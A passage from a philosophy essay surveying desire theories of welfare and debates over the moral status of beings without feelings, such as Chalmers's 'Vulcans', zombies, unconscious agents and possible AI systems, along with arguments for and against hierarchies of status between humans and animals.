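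This also makes it easier to explain self-sacrifice, which Darwall thought an account of welfare must allow for. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it because you think that's the right thing to do. You did what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but what appealed to you was eating the slice yourself. Heathwood can therefore say that you acted against your own interests.

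If the addict finds the drug appealing, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him. A drug with no side effects, no rising doses and no trouble with supply is more like a new food or hobby that someone comes to love. This is fairly convincing, but perhaps only because people enjoy their hobbies. Heathwood thinks that someone who is attracted to a thing and believes it is happening thereby takes pleasure in it. His theory is still not hedonism, because the woman can be attracted to the idea of a repaired gravestone, and benefit from the repair, without ever finding out about it.

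Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, doubts that there are two kinds of desire. A person can start a project excited, carry on without enthusiasm and then become excited again, apparently with the same desire throughout. But Heathwood had already allowed that desire might be a single state with two dimensions, and his theory needs only the dimension of attraction.

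Mariqueo-Russell's point about anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure or enthusiasm, is harder to answer. A mildly depressed man might visit his sister every Sunday because he wants to stay close to her, although he doesn't look forward to it. If only attraction counts, the visits may benefit him only through their effects. Heathwood could say that some attraction remains, even if the man hardly notices it, and that losing the rest is part of what makes depression so bad. The visits would then benefit him less than if he were well. That seems plausible unless the benefit shrinks almost to zero.

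### Counting blades of grass

A strong, enthusiastic desire can still seem too pointless to matter. The standard example comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a man whose one pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Critics of the desire theory use this example to argue that getting what one wants can be worthless. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, points out that Rawls himself thought counting grass was good for the man, who is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

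Bruckner defends this with a test he also applies to ordinary desires. A desire counts towards welfare if and only if the person could, if asked, describe its object in a way that lets others understand what she sees in it, even if they don't find it attractive themselves. Someone who wants to watch the sunset might say that the colours are gorgeous. If she could say only that her parents brought her up to do it, Bruckner would conclude that watching it does her no good. The grass counter passes if he finds the work soothing, or is delighted to discover how much the blades differ.

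Some desire theorists think no test is necessary. Mark Lukas would like the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. He accepts that he would benefit if it were, but only negligibly, because this is one small desire among a vast number. Bruckner replies that a man might organize his whole life around counting grass, so his desire would not be small. Theorists who count only informed desires may be unable to exclude this desire, since the man could have it without being wrong about anything.

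It is less clear that a desire counts because the person can explain it. In *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, Lin argues that a desire counts because something about its object attracts the person. On this view, the grass counter's explanation is only evidence that he is attracted to the counting. Lin's version fits the dog's case better. The dog can't explain its wish to anyone, so if Bruckner's test applied to every creature, relieving the toothache would not benefit the dog by satisfying its desire.

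Both views limit which desires count, but among those that do, a stronger one can still bring a greater benefit. Someone who thinks counting grass is worthless, however much the man loves it, has to reject the desire theory altogether and explain what else would be better for him to do.

### Wanting to be badly off

A desire theory can also contradict itself if someone wants his life to go badly. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, shows how. Suppose a man sitting in a bar, full of self-loathing, wants his welfare to be below zero. He wants this for its own sake, with a strength of 10. He would also like a cold beer, some peanuts and warmer weather, and taken together these desires leave him at −6. His wish to be badly off is either satisfied or frustrated:

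- If it is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4. But then he is not badly off, so the wish is not satisfied.
- If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16. But then he is badly off, so the wish is satisfied.

The contradiction depends on how strong the desires are. If the man satisfied a desire of strength 20 for peanuts, and his only other desire was a wish of strength 10 to be badly off, that wish would be frustrated and his welfare would be 20 − 10 = 10. There would be no contradiction.

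One repair is to deny that anyone can have the desire to be badly off when it leads to a contradiction. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) says he thinks this desire does not refute the theory. Skow reports Heathwood's point that some desires, such as a desire that this very desire not be satisfied, are paradoxical on any theory of welfare, and that it is natural to say nobody could have them. The man in the bar may really want something else, such as for none of his other desires to be satisfied.

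Skow finds this strained. As the man eats his peanuts, his desire for them weakens until its strength falls below 10. At that moment he would have to stop wanting to be badly off, although from his point of view only his appetite has changed. The theory also contradicts itself if Ada's only desire is for Bill to be well off and Bill's only desire is for Ada to be badly off, yet people obviously can feel this way about each other.

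Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from 1 (completely satisfied) to −1 (completely frustrated). A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer has nearly got what she wanted, which may be worth something to her. Suppose the welfare of the man in the bar can range from −20 to 20, and the degree to which his wish to be badly off is satisfied falls linearly from 1 at the bottom of that range to −1 at the top. At a welfare of −4, the wish is satisfied to degree 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. It then adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the −6 from his other desires, which gives −4, the welfare we started with.

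The method works for any range and any smooth curve, because the man's wish contributes less as his welfare rises, so the two sides must match at some level. It does not work if the wish switches from fully satisfied to fully frustrated at exactly zero. Skow doubts that anyone has such a desire, and thinks introspection couldn't show that someone did. This limitation seems acceptable, since few people who want to be badly off have an exact threshold in mind.

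### The monument

A stronger desire may not give someone a proportionally stronger claim to others' help, even if its strength determines how much they benefit from satisfying it. Scanlon begins *Preference and urgency* by noting that moral arguments often need a standard for comparing different people's benefits and sacrifices. He calls a standard subjective if it is based only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. In his best-known example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thinks the man's claim to help with the monument need not be as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

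The argument is short:

1. If the strength of a preference determined the strength of a claim, the man's claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to help with food.
2. It is not.

So the strength of a preference does not by itself determine the strength of a claim. Both preferences belong to the same man, so a faulty comparison between minds cannot explain the result.

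A desire theorist can accept this conclusion by saying that the monument would benefit the man more than the food, but that other people have less of a duty to provide it. This is harder for a utilitarian who accepts the desire theory, because she thinks the reason to help depends on the size of the benefit. She might answer that devotion is easier to fake than hunger, and that a well-fed man can build the monument himself. These are good reasons for a government to fund meals rather than monuments, but they would not apply to someone who knew that the man was sincere and could not build it alone.

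The second premise looks weaker when nobody else needs help. Suppose a stranger can give the man either a month's food or the stones for his monument, at the same cost, and he asks for the stones. If he will survive either way, she seems to put her priorities ahead of his if she insists on the food. But if she could feed a hungry neighbour instead, most people would think she should, even if the neighbour wants the food less than the man wants his stones. Perhaps need determines how much people can ask of others, and the strength of their preferences determines what form the help should take. Strength of preference would then be one factor among several, which is compatible with Scanlon's example.

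Scanlon thought that the reasons for using an objective standard might be circular as well as inconclusive. For example, someone might argue that food is urgent because people have a strong claim to it, and that they have a strong claim to it because it is urgent. A defender of the standard could try to avoid this circularity by pointing out that nearly everyone wants food very much. But then the standard would again rest on preferences, though those of most people rather than those of the man who wants the monument.

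The woman is in much the same position as the man. She may have skipped meals to save for the repair, but Scanlon would not conclude that the executor owes her the repair as he would owe her a meal. By most objective standards, severe pain is urgent but repairing a gravestone is not, so an executor who gave the two claimants equal status would probably choose the dog.

Two of the quotations at the front of the collection *Preferences* are less opposed than they look. Rawls says that desires, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice, so he could allow intensity to matter alongside other things. The philosopher William James asks whether any demand, however slight, of any creature, however weak, ought not to be satisfied for its own sake. He is asking whether a demand counts at all, and does not say that a stronger one counts for more.

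### Expensive tastes

People have expensive tastes when satisfying them costs more than satisfying others to the same extent. Suppose Leo and Marta share £100 for food. Leo likes lentils, and every £1 spent on him satisfies one unit of desire. Marta has taught herself to care about oysters, and satisfying one unit of her desire costs £4. If the aim is to satisfy them equally, Marta should get £80 and Leo £20, which gives them 20 units each. This seems unfair to Leo, who has to eat less because Marta cultivated a taste for oysters.

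A theory that lets the strength of desires determine claims could aim to satisfy as much desire as possible rather than aim at equality. Leo would then get the whole £100, because it would produce 100 units for him and only 25 for Marta. If Marta wanted her oysters five times as strongly, the money would produce 125 units for her, and Leo would get nothing. He could fairly complain too, especially if she had strengthened her desire on purpose.

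Now suppose that Marta is diabetic and needs insulin, which costs as much as the oysters did and which she wants just as strongly. Leo would have much less to complain about if most of the money went to her. The cost and the strength of the desire are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, such as how badly she needs the thing or whether she chose to want it. Strength may still matter, though. If Marta needed neither oysters nor mussels and they cost the same, it would be odd to buy her the ones she liked less.

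### People who have learned to want little

Preferences are adaptive when people have adjusted them to what they can get. A farm worker who has never had medical care may have stopped hoping for it, so her preference for a clinic in her village may have a strength of only 2, while the landowner's preference for a second swimming pool has a strength of 8. If claims were proportional to strength of preference, his claim would be four times as strong as hers because she has been poor for so long.

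Heathwood (2005) argues that desires of this kind, which he calls "poorly cultivated", are also compatible with the desire theory. A desire theorist can reply that the worker's wish for a clinic is a poor guide to what the clinic would do for her. She strongly wants her back to stop hurting and her children to grow up, and a clinic would help with both, even if she has never thought of it that way. This reply is right about most poor people, who still want a great deal, but it does not work for someone who has learned to want less of everything, including freedom from pain.

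A theorist could instead count what the worker would want if she knew what good medical care was like. But people's informed desires can be very different from their actual ones. James Griffin remarks, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that nobody would do him a favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would want it with a trained palate. A clinic differs from caviar because it would cure the worker whether or not she had learned to appreciate it. However, a theorist who makes this point comes close to the objective list view that health is good for her whatever she wants.

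Ignoring all adaptive preferences would not solve the problem. A footballer who loses a leg may come to love chess, and it would be insulting to treat that love as a symptom of his injury. The farm worker's case seems different because she has given up hope of something she should have had all along. If so, the strength of a preference is good evidence of what matters to someone only when her circumstances have given her a fair chance to form it. We then need some standard besides preferences to judge whether she had that chance.

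### Malicious preferences

Harsanyi wanted social decisions to depend on people's preferences, but he excluded clearly antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Suppose a thousand people each have a preference of strength 1 for watching a man be humiliated, and his preference to avoid it has a strength of 500. If every preference counts, the humiliation produces a net gain of 500. Harsanyi would exclude the spectators' malicious preferences, which leaves only the man's preference and a net loss of 500.

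Heathwood is not sure whether Harsanyi meant that satisfying a malicious desire does not benefit the person who has it, or only that society should ignore the benefit. The second view is easier to defend. Bruckner accepts that someone who wants to push pedestrians in front of buses is better off, as far as that desire goes, if he does it. The desire theory is about what is good for him, and acting terribly may be good for him. A hedonist likewise has to say either that a sadist's pleasure does not benefit him or that society should ignore the benefit.

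Most people would not think the spectators had a better claim if they wanted the humiliation ten times as much. Strength seems irrelevant here, though it still matters when we compare two harmless wishes. A utilitarian who counts every preference could reply that malice is usually weaker than the suffering it causes, so it will rarely outweigh that suffering. But on her view, the combined preferences of a large enough crowd could still outweigh it.

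Harsanyi's list is also broader than it may seem. A tenant whose landlord has cheated her for years may want very much to see him fined. Her wish comes from resentment, but it is not obviously malicious. Before excluding it, Harsanyi would have to decide whether her resentment is justified, and he could not decide that by measuring how strong it is.

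## Minds with preferences but no pleasure or pain

People who think that a strong wish gives someone a claim to others' help may be picturing how happy or disappointed that person will be. Philosophers imagine beings that want things but never feel pleasure or pain to test whether the wish would matter without the feeling.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes conscious beings he calls philosophical Vulcans. There is something it is like to be them, and they see, hear, think and act, but they never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still have aims, such as advancing science or helping their families, which they pursue because they judge them important. The name comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans have emotions but have learned to control them. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot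 feel pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness, is about halfway to being one, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

A philosophical zombie, by contrast, behaves like a human but has no experiences. It is one example of an unconscious agent, a being that plans and chooses without experiencing anything. Other unconscious agents might not resemble humans. For example, a machine might rank the possible outcomes and work out how to bring about the one it ranks highest.

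Suppose an astronomer has spent thirty years on a catalogue of faint stars, and a fire destroys it. If she is an ordinary human, she is heartbroken. If she is a Vulcan, she judges that she has lost something important but feels no distress. If she is a zombie, she cries and says she is heartbroken, but she experiences nothing. A hedonist has to conclude that the fire harms only the human astronomer. A desire theorist who counts every desire can say the fire harms all three, and harms them equally if they wanted the catalogue equally strongly.

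### Broad and narrow sentientism

Sentientism is the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. Narrow sentientists, such as Bentham and Singer, define sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while broad sentientists define it as the capacity for any conscious experience. Chalmers now prefers the names "affective sentientism" and "consciousness sentientism", because readers can't tell from "narrow" and "broad" what the views are.

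Both kinds of sentientist exclude zombies from moral status, but only the narrow kind also exclude Vulcans. Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a being that can suffer has moral status. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that it is more controversial to claim that consciousness alone is enough for moral status.

### Killing a Vulcan to save an hour

Chalmers starts with a runaway trolley that will kill either one human or five zombies. He would save the human. He is much less sure about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would let the chicken die, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than the chicken.

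He has no such doubts about Vulcans. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and "monstrous" to kill one to avoid an hour's drive. He would not want to become a Vulcan, because he would lose a great deal, but he thinks killing one is about as bad as killing a human. If he is right, a being can have full moral status without being able to feel pleasure or pain.

This would refute narrow sentientism, but it would not quite establish that consciousness is sufficient for moral status, because Vulcans also think and have aims. Chalmers is fairly confident that either conscious thought or the experience of acting is enough on its own. He is less sure about a creature that has only simple sensations, though he is inclined to give it partial status.

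Chalmers supports his judgment about Vulcans by imagining humans whose feelings are all extremely faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make such a difference to their moral status. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people who feel things less strongly than average also matter less, which he finds monstrous.

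A hedonist who gives everyone equal status can avoid a sudden drop in the wrongness of killing between a very calm person and a Vulcan. Suppose an emotional person's future contains 100 units of net pleasure, the calm person's contains 1 and the Vulcan's contains 0. By dying, the calm person loses only one unit more than the Vulcan, but the emotional person loses a hundred times as much as the calm person. The hedonist therefore needs some other reason to think that killing the calm person is just as wrong as killing the emotional one.

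The judgment about Vulcans also may not be a response to their consciousness. A commenter on the forum post *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp* agrees that destroying a planet of Vulcans to save a shrimp seems monstrous, but finds it just as monstrous to destroy a planet of sophisticated beings with no experiences. Anyone who shares both reactions may be responding to the beings' intelligence or plans instead.

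### Smithies's reply

Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* (2025), agrees with Chalmers that zombies lack moral status but argues that Vulcans lack it too. He first questions whether Chalmers's intuition about killing Vulcans shows that they have moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a commute, yet neither has moral status. They matter because of what they do for beings that have it, and the same may be true of Vulcans. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else, and that it is comparable to killing a human, not to burning a painting. This clarifies his intuition but gives people who don't share it no new reason to accept it.

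Smithies's main argument is that if zombies have no moral status, there should be a reason why. Chalmers suggested in *Reality+* (2022) that consciousness is the ground of all value, but Smithies objects that something can be valuable without being good for anyone. A universe containing one creature in constant pain may be more wonderful than a lifeless one, but that doesn't make the creature better off. So even if consciousness is valuable, it may not benefit every being that has it.

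He illustrates this with the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It sees red things and may think "That is red", but it is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies cannot see what would make its life go better or worse. By Chalmers's definition, the Blob is a Vulcan, though a much less sophisticated one than the astronomer.

Smithies thinks we can explain why zombies and Blobs have no welfare by developing Railton's idea that whatever benefits a person must be able to engage her. He argues as follows:

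1. A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. These attitudes give it such reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in the things they are about.
3. Neither zombies nor Vulcans can feel pleasure.

So neither zombies nor Vulcans have welfare. Smithies also assumes that only beings with welfare have moral status, and concludes that neither has any.

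Smithies supports the claim about pleasure with Quinn's radio man, who will press a button if he believes it will turn on a radio, although neither the result nor the thought of it pleases him. Smithies thinks the man has no reason at all to press it, whereas someone who walks to a shop for beer does have a reason, because the thought of drinking the beer pleases him. He also thinks that more elaborate plans would not give the radio man a reason. If being moved to act were enough for welfare, zombies would have welfare too, since they can be moved to act in exactly the same ways as Vulcans.

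### The premise on which they divide

Chalmers doubts that something must engage a being to benefit it, but he mainly disputes the claim that attitudes give reasons only through pleasure. He notes that the radio man sees nothing good about turning on radios, whereas a Vulcan scientist believes that advancing science is important. He thinks this belief and the desire it supports can together justify what she does.

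Smithies replies that beliefs about value need justification themselves. The astronomer's belief that her catalogue is important can justify years of work only if she has a good reason for the belief, and then the justification comes from that reason. He thinks a feeling of pleasure can stop this regress of reasons because people can be pleased about something for no further reason. Chalmers answers that the same argument would cast doubt on beliefs about mathematics. Philosophers have several ways of stopping the regress there, such as allowing that some beliefs are justified without further support, and he sees no reason these would not work for beliefs about value.

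Chalmers seems right that the astronomer can have a reason to finish the catalogue even if it never pleases her. But this does not show that finishing it would benefit her, because people often have good reasons to do things that don't benefit them, as Darwall's examples of self-sacrifice suggest. Chalmers also needs a theory of welfare on which her success is good for her. A desire theory that counts unfelt desires would give that result, but it may count the zombie's desires as well.

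Chalmers accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that zombies can have desires without feelings. He thinks that such desires are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but he does not have the same intuition about zombies. He tentatively suggests that this is because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires can be good for someone only if they are conscious. Smithies would probably say that this repeats the claim that needs explaining. Chalmers admits that his views are unsettled and that zombies might have some moral status.

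Luke Roelofs proposes, as a compromise, that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that can motivate it, whether or not they feel good or bad. Chalmers calls this "a much more tenable view" than narrow sentientism. Roelofs's view includes the Vulcan astronomer but excludes the Blob and the zombie. Chalmers worries that it would also exclude a being that thinks about mathematics all day without any motivation. He believes it would be very wrong to kill such a being, though he is not sure that anything could think without wanting to.

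### Shepherd on the value of conscious states

In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Joshua Shepherd took a position close to Smithies's. He argued that an experience has value of its own, good or bad, only if it includes some positive or negative feeling. He compared two worlds from an example by Andrew Lee. One contains only a creature that experiences slight brightness, and the other contains only a creature that experiences nothing. Shepherd thought neither world was better.

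In his view, thoughts and perceptions can add to the value of an experience that includes some feeling, but they add none to an experience without feeling. Watching a loved one suffer, for example, may be worse than watching a film character suffer, even if the feelings are similar, because the rest of the experience is different.

This could affect the treatment of real animals. Shepherd cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that spiders may perceive the world in sophisticated ways but show little evidence of motivating feelings, while slugs and snails may be the other way round. If so, Shepherd's account would favour protecting slugs before spiders. Chalmers doubts that many animals are Vulcans, because feelings seem to be one of the oldest forms of consciousness. He thinks artificial systems are more likely to be Vulcans, since it is clearer how to build something like perception or reasoning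 than something like feeling. Narrow sentientists could then treat a conscious machine as a tool, which Chalmers thinks might be a moral catastrophe.

In a later paper, *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd is less confident that feelings are necessary. He finds it hard to deny that a Vulcan's mental life has any value, but also hard to explain where that value would come from. A Vulcan has many more experiences than Lee's creature, but if one experience of slight brightness is worth nothing, it is not obvious why adding the feel of a breeze on the arm and a memory of walking to a café would create value.

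The best explanation he finds is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with valuable things, a relation philosophers call acquaintance. But philosophers who believe in acquaintance often think we are acquainted only with our own experiences, and a Vulcan has few experiences that are clearly valuable. A zombie might also know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and make plans based on that knowledge. Unless direct contact is morally special, the zombie seems to have much the same claim as the Vulcan.

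Smithies and Shepherd both think it is hard to include Vulcans while excluding zombies. Smithies is sure that zombies do not count, so he excludes both. Shepherd argues that anyone who includes Vulcans should feel some pressure to include zombies too, though he thinks reasonable people could hold any of these views.

### Moral status from agency alone

Kagan accepts that unconscious agents can have moral status. In an example Shepherd quotes, a scientist is about to cut open a robot child to see how it works. The child's mother, also a robot, arrives and begs him to stop. Neither robot is sentient. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because these robots are agents with their own plans and ambitions.

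Uriah Kriegel replies that words in the story such as "desperately" and "angry" lead readers to imagine feelings that the robots do not have. This is a fair complaint. Shepherd suggests a better example, a Vulcan that has lost its consciousness and does not pretend otherwise. It does not claim to suffer and only asks others to respect its goals. Shepherd cannot find a good reason to give it less empathy than a conscious Vulcan. Many people will find this case less moving than Kagan's, but they may also find a Vulcan less moving than a human.

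A defender of Kagan has to show that unconscious beings can be agents. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being could act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. If she is right, an unconscious being might be able to wrong others, but it would not follow that others could wrong it, because having duties is different from having moral status.

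François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, starts from the nature of consciousness instead. He notes that people worry a great deal about pain during surgery but hardly at all about whatever unconscious processes in an anaesthetised patient most resemble pain. The difference seems obvious because people who attend to their own pain seem to see directly that it is bad. But Kammerer thinks the mind consists entirely of ordinary material processes, and consciousness does not seem that way from the inside. He concludes that either consciousness does not exist or introspection misrepresents it. Either way, he argues, people have less reason to trust their impression that consciousness has a unique kind of value.

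Someone could accept Kammerer's materialism and still think that pain is bad because of how it feels. People knew that water relieved thirst long before they knew what water was, and they may likewise know that pain is bad while being wrong about its nature. Kammerer also worries that there may be no precise fact about which processes are conscious. An ethics based on desire might have the same problems. It is often unclear whether a simple creature has desires, and people's desires seem to matter partly because people feel them. Leonard Dung has defended sentientism against Kammerer's arguments, but Kammerer (2024) maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* that the arguments still work.

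Even if they do, they would only remove a reason for thinking that consciousness is special, not show that agency gives a being moral status. Kammerer himself warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides all creatures into those that matter and those that do not.

### Whether anything goes well or badly for an unconscious agent

David DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who do certain things just because they are right. He thinks they have nothing at stake, because they do not care whether they succeed. It seems even clearer that an unconscious planner has nothing at stake. If someone deletes its star catalogue, its goal will go unmet, but it may be hard to believe that anything bad has happened to the planner.

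Recent critics of the consciousness requirement reply that most theories of welfare do not support this reaction. Leibo et al. (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini that leading theories of welfare and of the mind together predict that some AI systems could have welfare without consciousness. For example, if welfare consists in satisfying desires, a system that has desires but no experiences would seem to be capable of welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists other possible grounds, including objective goods such as knowledge, and agency that involves reflecting on one's goals.

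Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini fail to establish their conclusion. One way to resist that conclusion is to distinguish what makes a life go better from what makes a being capable of having a better or worse life. Satisfied desires might benefit every being that has welfare, even though only sentient beings have welfare. This view is consistent, but it has to explain why a being needs feelings to benefit if the benefit itself does not involve them.

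Another reason for caution, given by Mogensen (2024) in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, is that the argument from desire may have implausible implications. People say that a company wants to enter a new market, and some philosophers think this is literally true. If any state that guides behaviour towards a goal counts as a desire, and satisfying any desire is a benefit, then companies have welfare too, although Mogensen observes that nobody feels sympathy for a company like Samsung.

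Mogensen's solution is to count only desires that involve a positive emotion or other affective state, or a disposition to have one, much as Heathwood counts only genuine attraction. This excludes a planner that merely pursues its goals. But Mogensen thinks emotions can occur without consciousness, so a more complicated unconscious being might still have welfare. Smithies would deny this, since he thinks a desire gives reasons only through pleasure that its subject can feel. Delon argues in *Agential value* that valence does not require sentience, and that any non-sentient beings with valence would have moral status.

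One might also accept that nothing goes well or badly for the planner and still think it has moral status. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that some possible beings have no welfare but are autonomous, and that others should respect their autonomy. This extends the idea that a preference can deserve respect even if satisfying it benefits nobody. Respect for autonomy seems most plausible here as a reason not to interfere. Deleting the planner's catalogue might be wrong even if nobody has a duty to buy it a better telescope. Even a very strong preference for the telescope might not create that duty, because the respect owed to someone's autonomy does not obviously increase with how much they want something.

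### Four beings under four theories

The table compares what four theories of welfare imply about a human, an animal with intense pains and few plans, a Vulcan, and an unconscious planner with very strong preferences. It leaves out claims to respect that do not depend on welfare, and assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally in every being. The mixed view in the table is one of many. It counts pleasures, pains, and the satisfied desires of any conscious being, whether or not the being feels those desires.

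On the unrestricted desire theory, the planner's preferences could easily outweigh those of humans. If it has a preference of strength 100 on some common scale, that outweighs the conflicting preferences of nine people at strength 10 each, even though only the people would feel disappointed. The mixed view avoids this result by requiring consciousness, but its supporters still have to explain why satisfying a desire that nobody feels should benefit a Vulcan and not the planner.

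| Being | Hedonism | Unrestricted desire theory | Desire theory limited to felt desires | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Has welfare, through pleasures and pains | Has welfare, through all desires | Has welfare, through felt desires | Has welfare, through feelings and desires |
| Animal with intense pains and few plans | Has welfare; its pain can be as bad as a human's | Has welfare, mostly through its strong desire for relief | Has welfare, because it feels that desire | Has welfare, mostly through its pain |
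| Vulcan | No welfare | Has welfare; its desires count as much as equally strong human ones | No welfare | Has welfare, through its desires alone |
| Unconscious planner with very strong preferences | No welfare | Has welfare; its preferences can outweigh a human's | No welfare, unless unconscious emotions are enough | No welfare |

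## Whether some beings have higher moral status than others

People who agree that a being has welfare can still disagree about how much its welfare counts. Suppose a man and a mouse have burns that hurt equally, and a rescuer has time to treat only one of them. Unitarians think the two have equally strong claims to treatment, while hierarchists think the man's claim is stronger. Brouwer and van der Deijl frame the question as whether the badness of a pain depends on who feels it. They reject two central premises of Kagan's argument for hierarchy.

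### Equal consideration of interests

According to Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, nobody may discount an animal's interests because it is less intelligent than a human. But a human may have more at stake than a mouse. In a passage quoted in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, Singer says that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, because humans anticipate more, remember in more detail and better understand what is happening. The human then has the stronger claim to help, even if the two have equal moral status.

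The same reasoning applies to death. Elizabeth Harman points out that, unlike a cat, an adult human who dies suddenly and painlessly had plans and has lost the chance to come to terms with dying and say goodbye. Unitarians and hierarchists would therefore often save the same individual. They disagree about the burns because the man and the mouse have the same amount at stake.

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, points out that unitarianism is compatible with almost any theory of right and wrong. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A unitarian deontologist who thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five has to say the same about killing one rabbit to save five people, unless something other than status makes the rabbit's death less serious. Kagan thinks unitarianism has the advantage that philosophers can extend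 a theory about people to animals without changing it. Hierarchists have to work out how each principle changes for beings of lower status, and he admits that they have barely started.

Kagan calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he does not think animals' lower status excuses it. Even if a hen's pain counts for a tenth as much as an equal human pain, a year of misery in a cage easily outweighs the pleasure someone gets from eating her.

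### Kagan's case for hierarchy

In his most general argument, Kagan observes that the features that make a being count, such as the capacities to feel and to choose, come in degrees. He thinks we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more, unless something explains why they don't. People have more of them than dogs, and dogs have more than fish, so people should have a higher status than dogs, and dogs a higher status than fish.

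He also argues that unitarianism gives animals too strong a claim to goods that people could share with them. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others, and prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Suppose the best possible life has a welfare of 10 for a mouse and 100 for a human, and we can give one extra unit of welfare to either a mouse at 9 or a human at 10. If the two have equal status, both egalitarians and prioritarians have to favour the mouse, because it is slightly worse off. This seems absurd, since the mouse is doing almost as well as a mouse can, while the human's life is going very badly.

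Tatjana Višak concludes from cases like this that no true theory of welfare puts humans so far above mice. Kagan instead blames the assumption of equal status, and would adjust each being's welfare for its status before comparing them. Dividing welfare by status would give the result he wants. If the mouse has 9 units of welfare and a status of 0.1, it would end up at 90, while the human would stay at 10. Multiplying, as we do with gains and losses, wouldn't work, because it would put the mouse at 0.9 and make it seem even worse off. The idea behind dividing would be that a being with lower status is entitled to less, so 9 units are nearly all the mouse could claim.

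This argument doesn't apply to a utilitarian who only adds up welfare, because she doesn't care who is worse off. In a forum discussion, Delon also replied that other morally relevant facts might explain why we should not shift resources to mice on a massive scale. Perhaps inequality matters only between members of the same society. Or perhaps we should compare how close each being is to its own best possible life, which would favour the human in Kagan's case. But if an incurable illness limited a woman's welfare to 12, and she were at 11, the second proposal would give her a weaker claim than a healthy person at 50, which seems unfair. Comparing her with a typical human would avoid this, but we would then have to explain why her species matters.

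### Counting a capacity twice

Hierarchists have to avoid counting the same capacity twice, as happened when B's more intense feelings raised both the harm of B's injury and B's status. If they think that a being with richer capacities has more to gain, and that each unit of its gain also counts for more, they need a separate reason for the second claim. Some banks pay a higher rate of interest on larger balances, so their richer customers benefit twice from the same fact, but these banks have a separate reason for the higher rate because one large account costs less to run than a thousand small ones.

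Kagan's account of status suggests a reply. He thinks more advanced psychological capacities both make more valuable lives possible and give a being higher status. If so, a life's value and its owner's status are two effects of the same capacities, and the life does not gain extra value merely because it was already valuable.

This answers the simplest form of the objection but does not provide the separate reason. Delon said he did not understand why a property should affect how we treat a being if the property had nothing to do with what could harm or benefit that being. If the man's ability to plan makes his burn worse for him, perhaps because the burn keeps him from his work, we have already counted that in the size of the harm. If his ability to plan doesn't make the burn worse, it is hard to see why it should make relieving the burn more important.

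The best response is probably that some capacities matter for reasons unrelated to welfare. A being that can make its own choices has a claim to make them, even when someone else would choose better for it. But this is a reason not to coerce the man, and it does not make his pain count for more. The philosopher James Rachels thought there was no such thing as moral standing in general, and that different characteristics justify different kinds of treatment. On his view, being able to suffer gives a being a claim not to be tortured, and being autonomous gives it a claim not to be coerced. The man would then have claims that the mouse lacks, but his claim to have his burn treated would be no stronger than the mouse's.

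Kagan accepts that a single scale of status may be too simple, but he thinks it is good enough for now. I disagree in the case of the burns, where we need to know whether capacities for thought and choice affect how much pain matters.

### People who feel more

Eric Schwitzgebel raises an egalitarian objection in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. Mercurial people feel more joy and suffering in everyday life than even-tempered people, but we do not normally think they deserve more moral consideration. Nor do we normally think that people deserve more consideration for being more rational, productive or creative.

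The intensity of people's feelings can still matter. If two sisters lose their father and one is far more distressed, a friend may reasonably visit her first. But nobody would conclude that the calmer sister's toothache matters less than the other's equally painful one. A unitarian can explain both judgments, because she holds that the sisters have equal status and that the more distressed one has more at stake in the visit. If she simply adds up welfare, though, she still struggles, as the hedonist does, to explain why killing a calm person is as wrong as killing an emotional one.

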